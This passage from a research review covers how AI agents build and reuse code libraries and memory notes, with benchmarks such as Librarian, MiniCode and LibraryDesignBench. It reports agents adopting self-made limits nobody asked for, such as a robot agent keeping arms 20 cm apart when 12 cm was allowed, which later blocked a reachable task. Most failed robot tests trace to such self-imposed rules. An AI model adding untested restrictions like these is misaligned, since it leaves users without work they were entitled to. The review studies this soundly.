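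Since similar runs often differ widely, the faulty check may not account for the whole gap. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, tested the effect of a false note more directly. They let 13 agents explore a simulated island for 30 hours each and keep notes between sessions. One agent had wrongly noted that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. The researchers deleted every mention of this belief, and in five one-hour tests the edited agent built significantly taller towers than the original.

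They also deleted a correct note, in which another agent had recorded that throwing a rock hard enough creates extra blocks. Without it, the agent built an average of two towers instead of six, while its scores on three other tasks did not change significantly. Individual notes can therefore greatly help or harm an agent's performance on specific tasks.

An error can also persist after the rule that introduced it is deleted. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how a faulty rule shapes an agent's later attempts, which then become the evidence for new rules.

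ASI and ReGAL test code before storing it. This is harder for robots because the test itself may be wrong. Li and colleagues report that, of 13 AI systems used to judge from images whether a robot had succeeded, the best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5.

Wang and colleagues saw milder inherited errors on real robot arms, where agents practised five tasks and carried their programs and notes from each task to the next. While learning to push a block, Claude Fable 5.1 decided to keep the arms at least 20 cm apart, although the safety system required only 12 cm. It never tested the larger margin. In a later task, this rule stopped its program from picking up a cup that the arm could have reached.

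Wang and colleagues examined 34 failed or partly successful tests by Fable 5.1 on real robot arms. In 29 of them, the program had stopped because of a limit or method the agent had chosen itself. Agents typically adopted such rules after a single incident. The researchers recommend retesting these rules and recording where each note came from. They also advise against letting an agent's own success check decide when practice ends, unless an independent check agrees.

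## Librarian and LibraryDesignBench: whether other agents can use the library

Most of SEAR's robot agents inherited libraries they had built themselves. But a software library usually has to serve many programs, including some written by people who didn't help design it. Librarian rewrites a set of existing programs around one shared library. In LibraryDesignBench, one agent writes a library and three others use it to solve problems.

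### How Librarian builds a shared library

Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, start with finished programs and refactor them. Their system, Librarian, builds on ReGAL:

1. A language model summarises each program, and Librarian groups programs with similar summaries. ReGAL grouped them by their task descriptions, but tasks that sound alike may need different methods.
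2. For each group, usually of three programs, the model picks useful functions from the library so far. It then writes several alternative refactorings, typically eight, each with its own new functions.
3. Librarian runs the original tests and rejects any refactoring that makes a program pass fewer of them.
4. It ranks the remaining refactorings by description length and adds the best one's functions to the library. If none is left, it keeps the original programs.

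The ranking uses this formula, where L is the library and ρ is a rewritten program:

length = −log p(L) − Σ log p(ρ | L), over all programs ρ

DreamCoder's compression rule has the same form, but here p is the probability that a language model assigns to the code. A token with a probability of 1/2 adds one bit to the length, and a token with a probability of 1/1,000 adds about ten. Ten predictable tokens add about as much length as one surprising token, so making code shorter but cryptic gains little.

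The choice of measure matters because it determines which functions later programs can use. For one group of three problems about binary numbers, two candidate refactorings passed the tests. The first added `build_max_beauty_perm`, a function that contained nearly the whole solution to one of the problems. The second added `compute_complement`, which flips every binary digit of a number, so that 5 (101) becomes 2 (010). Librarian ranked the second higher, and its function is more likely to be useful elsewhere.

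The project page for *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* compares description length with token count and two standard measures of code quality. Ranking by description length produced functions that programs called more often than ranking by any of the other measures. Fourteen people who compared pairs of refactorings also tended to prefer the ones with the shortest description length. But this preference was statistically significant only against one of the code-quality measures, so the advantage over counting tokens is uncertain.

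### Compression and correctness on MiniCode

Kovačič and colleagues also created MiniCode, a benchmark for this kind of refactoring. One part has collections of 30 solutions to programming-competition problems. The table compares Librarian with coding agents, which could plan, edit and run tests on their own. A description length of 100% is the same as that of the original programs.

| System | Description length (% of original) | Tests passed (%) |
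|---|---:|---:|
| Librarian with o4-mini | 53 | 90.7 |
| Codex with o4-mini | 83 | 74.2 |
| Codex with codex-mini | 87 | 82.0 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 77 | 84.4 |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 107 | 82.5 or 93.9 |

The paper gives two different pass rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the higher one is right, this agent passed at a higher rate than Librarian, though it made the code longer. Librarian's results cover ten collections, while the detailed results for the agents cover eight.

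Librarian raised the share of tests passed by about six percentage points. Refactoring alone should not fix wrong answers, so this gain probably comes from making eight attempts per group and using tests to choose among them. The comparison did not control for how much computation Librarian and the agents used.

Some of the reduction in description length can come from how the formula scores a program that follows a library. In all eight collections, codex-mini's programs had exactly the same complexity and pass rate as the originals and about 230 more tokens. It had apparently changed almost nothing, yet the measured description length fell by 13%. Librarian's programs and library had a third fewer tokens than the originals, which is firmer evidence than the description length that it shortened the code.

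Each library had about ten functions. Programs called each function five times on average, although 38% of the functions were used only once. These counts come from the same programs that Librarian extracted the functions from, so they show shared code but not reuse on later tasks.

### Refactoring whole projects

MiniCode's other original part consists of software projects of about 200 or 6,500 lines each, which language models wrote as variations on a theme. The coding agents did badly on these projects. When Claude Code both planned and carried out the refactoring, the description length of the small projects grew to between 2.5 and 9.1 times the original. With the newer Sonnet 4, the description length of the large projects still grew by 22 to 115%. In one case, Claude Code imported a function from the shared library and then redefined it in the program. Kovačič and colleagues did not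 run Librarian's full method on these projects.

Agents also have trouble deciding what to refactor. Thillen, Mündler and colleagues found in *CodeTaste* that agents could refactor code when given detailed instructions. But when GPT-5.2 was told only which general area to improve, its choices matched those of human developers 7.9% of the time. A separate planning stage raised this to 15.1%.

Later experiments, described on the project page, gave better results on real software. The researchers used Librarian on ten files from Transformers, a widely used package of language models. They split the files into two groups of five, and Claude Code wrote 15 candidates for each group. The description length fell to 67% of the original, and the package still passed all its tests. Each candidate took about 30 minutes to write and test, so all 30 would take about 15 hours if run one after another.

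### Whether Librarian's libraries help with new tasks

Kovačič and colleagues tested the ranking method on held-out drawing and date tasks. They had ReGAL write five refactorings at a time instead of one, and chose among them by description length. With GPT-3.5, success rose from 49.3% to 69.9% on drawing and from 90.2% to 94.7% on dates. They did not test an agent with the competition libraries on new competition problems.

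So a better choice of functions can help a model solve more new tasks, at least simple ones. But the improved version used more computation to build its library.

Librarian tested a different kind of transfer in the Transformers experiment, where it used a library built from five model files to refactor five others. Their description length fell to 73% of the original, so the library's functions suited code that wasn't used to build it. However, that code already worked, so the test doesn't show whether the library would help anyone write a new program.

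In *Super Library Agent*, Sung, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran Librarian with a newer model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, on sets of eight related websites. Librarian shortened the code by only 4.5%, and the websites worked about as well as before. Their own system, which updates the library after every new website and rewrites the older sites to use it, shortened the code by 9%, again with no statistically significant change in how well the sites worked.

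They also gave one of their finished libraries to an agent that had not helped build it. The agent's websites passed 84.4% of the functional tests with the library and 81.0% without it, and the total code, including the library, was 11% shorter. But the library seems to have come from earlier versions of the same eight websites, so this test was probably not held out.

### LibraryDesignBench: one agent designs, three others use

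*Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LibraryDesignBench, which measures a library by how well it serves its users. An agent first writes a library for a given purpose, such as searching text or simulating traffic. Three cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna, GLM 5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, then write programs with it.

The designer writes the library from a specification, not from solved tasks. The specification lists the required features and gives two or three examples of problems the library should help with. LibraryDesignBench therefore tests whether agents can make a usable library, but not the rest of the library-learning cycle. The example problems also count toward the score, so the designer has already seen a small part of the test.

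LibraryDesignBench has 15 libraries to design and 242 problems to solve with them, in four programming languages. One library is for command-line programs in Rust. A test program has to treat `-ndocs`, `-n=docs`, `-n docs` and `--site-name=docs` as the same instruction. If the library is good, the agent describes the option once and the library handles all four spellings; otherwise the agent has to write some of that code itself.

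Each program's score depends on the share of tests it passes, q, and its simplicity, s:

score = 100 · q² · s

To calculate s, Orlanski and colleagues compare the program with a reference solution that experts wrote using an established human-made library. They use four measures: lines of code, two measures of branching, and one based on the number and variety of symbols. For each measure, they divide the reference's value by the program's and count any ratio above 1 as 1. The average of the four results is s.

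Suppose a program passes 90% of its tests, and the reference's values are 50, 60, 40 and 70% of the program's. Then s is 0.55, and the score is 100 × 0.9² × 0.55, or about 44.6. Squaring q gives more weight to correctness. A program that is as simple as the reference but passes only 80% of its tests scores 64, while one that passes every test but is 1.5 times as large scores 67.

### Simpler programs, but no more tests passed

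Each designer wrote three versions of every library. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the three models that used them:

| Library | Score | Tests passed (%) | Simplicity (%) | Cost per problem |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5's | 48.9 | 86.6 | 64.5 | $0.174 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's | 47.5 | 86.1 | 62.7 | $0.198 |
| Human-written | 46.6 | 85.4 | 61.5 | $0.240 |
| GPT-6 Astra's | 45.1 | 85.7 | 58.7 | $0.155 |
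| None | 34.4 | 86.4 | 46.3 | $0.098 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro's | 31.2 | 84.9 | 42.0 | $0.175 |

Opus 5.5's libraries scored 2.3 points higher than the human-written ones, which scored 12.3 points higher than no library. DeepSeek V4 Pro's libraries made the programs more complicated and scored lower than no library. Agents' libraries for the language Haskell were also often harmful, with about 70% of the combinations of library designer and task scoring lower than no library.

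Nearly all of these differences come from simplicity. The share of tests passed stayed between 84.1 and 86.6% in every condition, and two of the three models passed the most tests with no library. This is partly because Orlanski and colleagues chose only problems that an agent could solve without a library. A library might have a larger effect on correctness with other problems.

The libraries did not make the programs cheaper to write. The human-written libraries more than doubled the cost per problem, mostly because the agents had to read them. Opus 5.5's libraries cost an average of $9.62 each to create and added 78% to the cost of each problem. Solving more problems with them could therefore never recover the cost of building them, unless the simpler programs saved work later.

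After an agent had finished eight websites, Sung and colleagues asked for a change that affected several of them. Agents added an average of 936 lines of code when the sites shared no library, 522 with Librarian's library and 256 with the library from Sung and colleagues' own system. The smaller changes were no more reliable. The changed websites passed 81.9% of the tests for the new behaviour without a shared library, 76.9% with Librarian's and 80.0% with Sung and colleagues'. The experiment covered only one round of changes, so it doesn't show whether the benefit lasts.

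An interface can also affect whether an agent succeeds. In *RUIBench* (2026), Claude Code's success rate at controlling a simulated robot ranged from 45.3 to 80.7% across different sets of commands. Poor libraries in LibraryDesignBench mainly led to longer programs, perhaps because an agent that writes software can work around an awkward library by writing its own code, while a robot agent can act only through the commands it has.

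### Why agents wrote code they did not need

Orlanski and colleagues examined 810 programs that used agent-written libraries, passed only some of their tests and were longer than the reference. For each program, an AI auditor identified the main reason for the extra code and the main reason for the failed tests:

| Problem with the library | Extra code (%) | Failed tests (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| A function nearly fits but can't be adapted | 35 | 17 |
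| A function fits but takes too much code to use | 29 | 8 |
| The feature is missing | 14 | 16 |
| A function has a bug or is too slow | 3 | 16 |
| The library has a solution, but the agent didn't find it or use it correctly | 18 | 43 |

Rigid and awkward interfaces, the first two rows, account for 64% of the extra code. The function `numbers` from the first example is rigid in this sense, because it always removes "n/a". An agent with a file that marks missing entries with "none" would have to write its own version. A second parameter would fix this without affecting existing calls:

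```python
def numbers(path, missing="n/a"):
    words = open(path).read().split()
    return [float(w) for w in words if w != missing]
```

Stitch would not add this parameter if every past file used "n/a", since it builds constant arguments into the function.

The most common cause of failed tests was that the agent found the right function but not a fact needed to use it properly, such as a default setting. Better documentation could prevent many of these failures, though LILO's documentation could do so only partly.

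These percentages are rough. One AI model judged each program once, with no human check, and the sample excluded programs that passed all their tests. The model also looked for a change to the library that would have prevented each problem, even when the mistake was the agent's, so the results may overstate how often the libraries were at fault.

Missing features still lowered scores on the problems that needed them. For example, people often expect to be able to shorten `--verbose` to `--verb`, but 24 of the 33 agent-written libraries for Rust commands did not easily support this. On problems that required it, those libraries scored 16.7 points lower than the others.

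### Agents that don't look, or look and don't use

LibraryUseBench, from the same study, gives eight models the human-written libraries and measures how well they use them. Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 66.9, and stronger models generally used the libraries better.

Most of the library's apparent benefit for GPT-5.6 Luna depended on detailed instructions to use it. Luna scored 33.3 without a library. When it had a library and a short prompt to use it and write little code, it scored 37.0, and in 24% of attempts it never opened the library's files. The standard prompt in LibraryDesignBench, which gave detailed steps for searching the library and replacing handwritten code, raised the score to 45.5.

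Luna also did much worse when it spent less effort on reasoning. At the low setting, it read an average of two library files instead of 15 and passed 51.4% of tests instead of 84.5%. In one attempt, it searched a text-search library for a way to match different forms of a word, such as "run" and "running". It read only the first 100 lines of the results, wrongly concluded that the library had no such feature, and scored 0. In all six attempts at higher settings, it found the feature and scored between 79 and 96.

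In other cases, agents read the relevant code and still don't use it. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents add features to real Python projects in five steps. In later steps, the instructions listed the functions the agents had written earlier and encouraged reuse. Every agent read at least 98.9% of its earlier functions that the reference solution called. Yet the share of these functions that agents called in their new code fell from 83.9% to 69.1% over the series.

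Duplicate code built up as a result. The share of projects containing a rewritten version of existing code rose from 13.8% after the first step to 50.8% after the fifth. The share of tests passed barely changed, so a benchmark that counted only passed tests would not detect the duplication. Giving agents the full source of their earlier functions barely helped, which suggests that better retrieval would not be enough.

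### Designing the library from examples of its use

Without special guidance, agents tended to imitate existing libraries. On 11 of the 15 tasks, they reproduced the main ideas of the human-written library, even though they had no internet access. For example, clap, the established library for Rust commands, has a long and a short way to describe options, and GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 copied the long one. The agents had probably learned these designs in training, so their scores may be a weaker measure of how well they would design a library for an unfamiliar purpose.

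Orlanski and colleagues then gave GPT-6 Astra further instructions, which changed its method in three ways:

- Before designing the library, it wrote 10 to 15 short programs that called functions that did not yet exist. It then had to make those programs work.
- It included the programs in the library as examples that other agents could run and copy.
- It gave other agents only a task, the library and its introductory guide. Where an agent guessed a wrong name or wrote a longer program than planned, Astra improved the library.

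The new libraries often replaced a chain of calls with a single call. The score rose from 44.1 to 46.4, almost level with the human-written libraries but still below the libraries Opus 5.5 designed without these instructions. The average cost of designing a library rose from $4.51 to $8.24, while the cost of using it stayed about the same.

The improvement came from simpler programs. When Orlanski and colleagues weighted each programming language equally, simpler programs added 2.5 points and lower correctness subtracted 0.9. They tested the three changes only in combination, so their separate effects are unknown. Astra was also told in its instructions that later agents would be scored on how little code they wrote, and this information may have helped as much as the new way of working.
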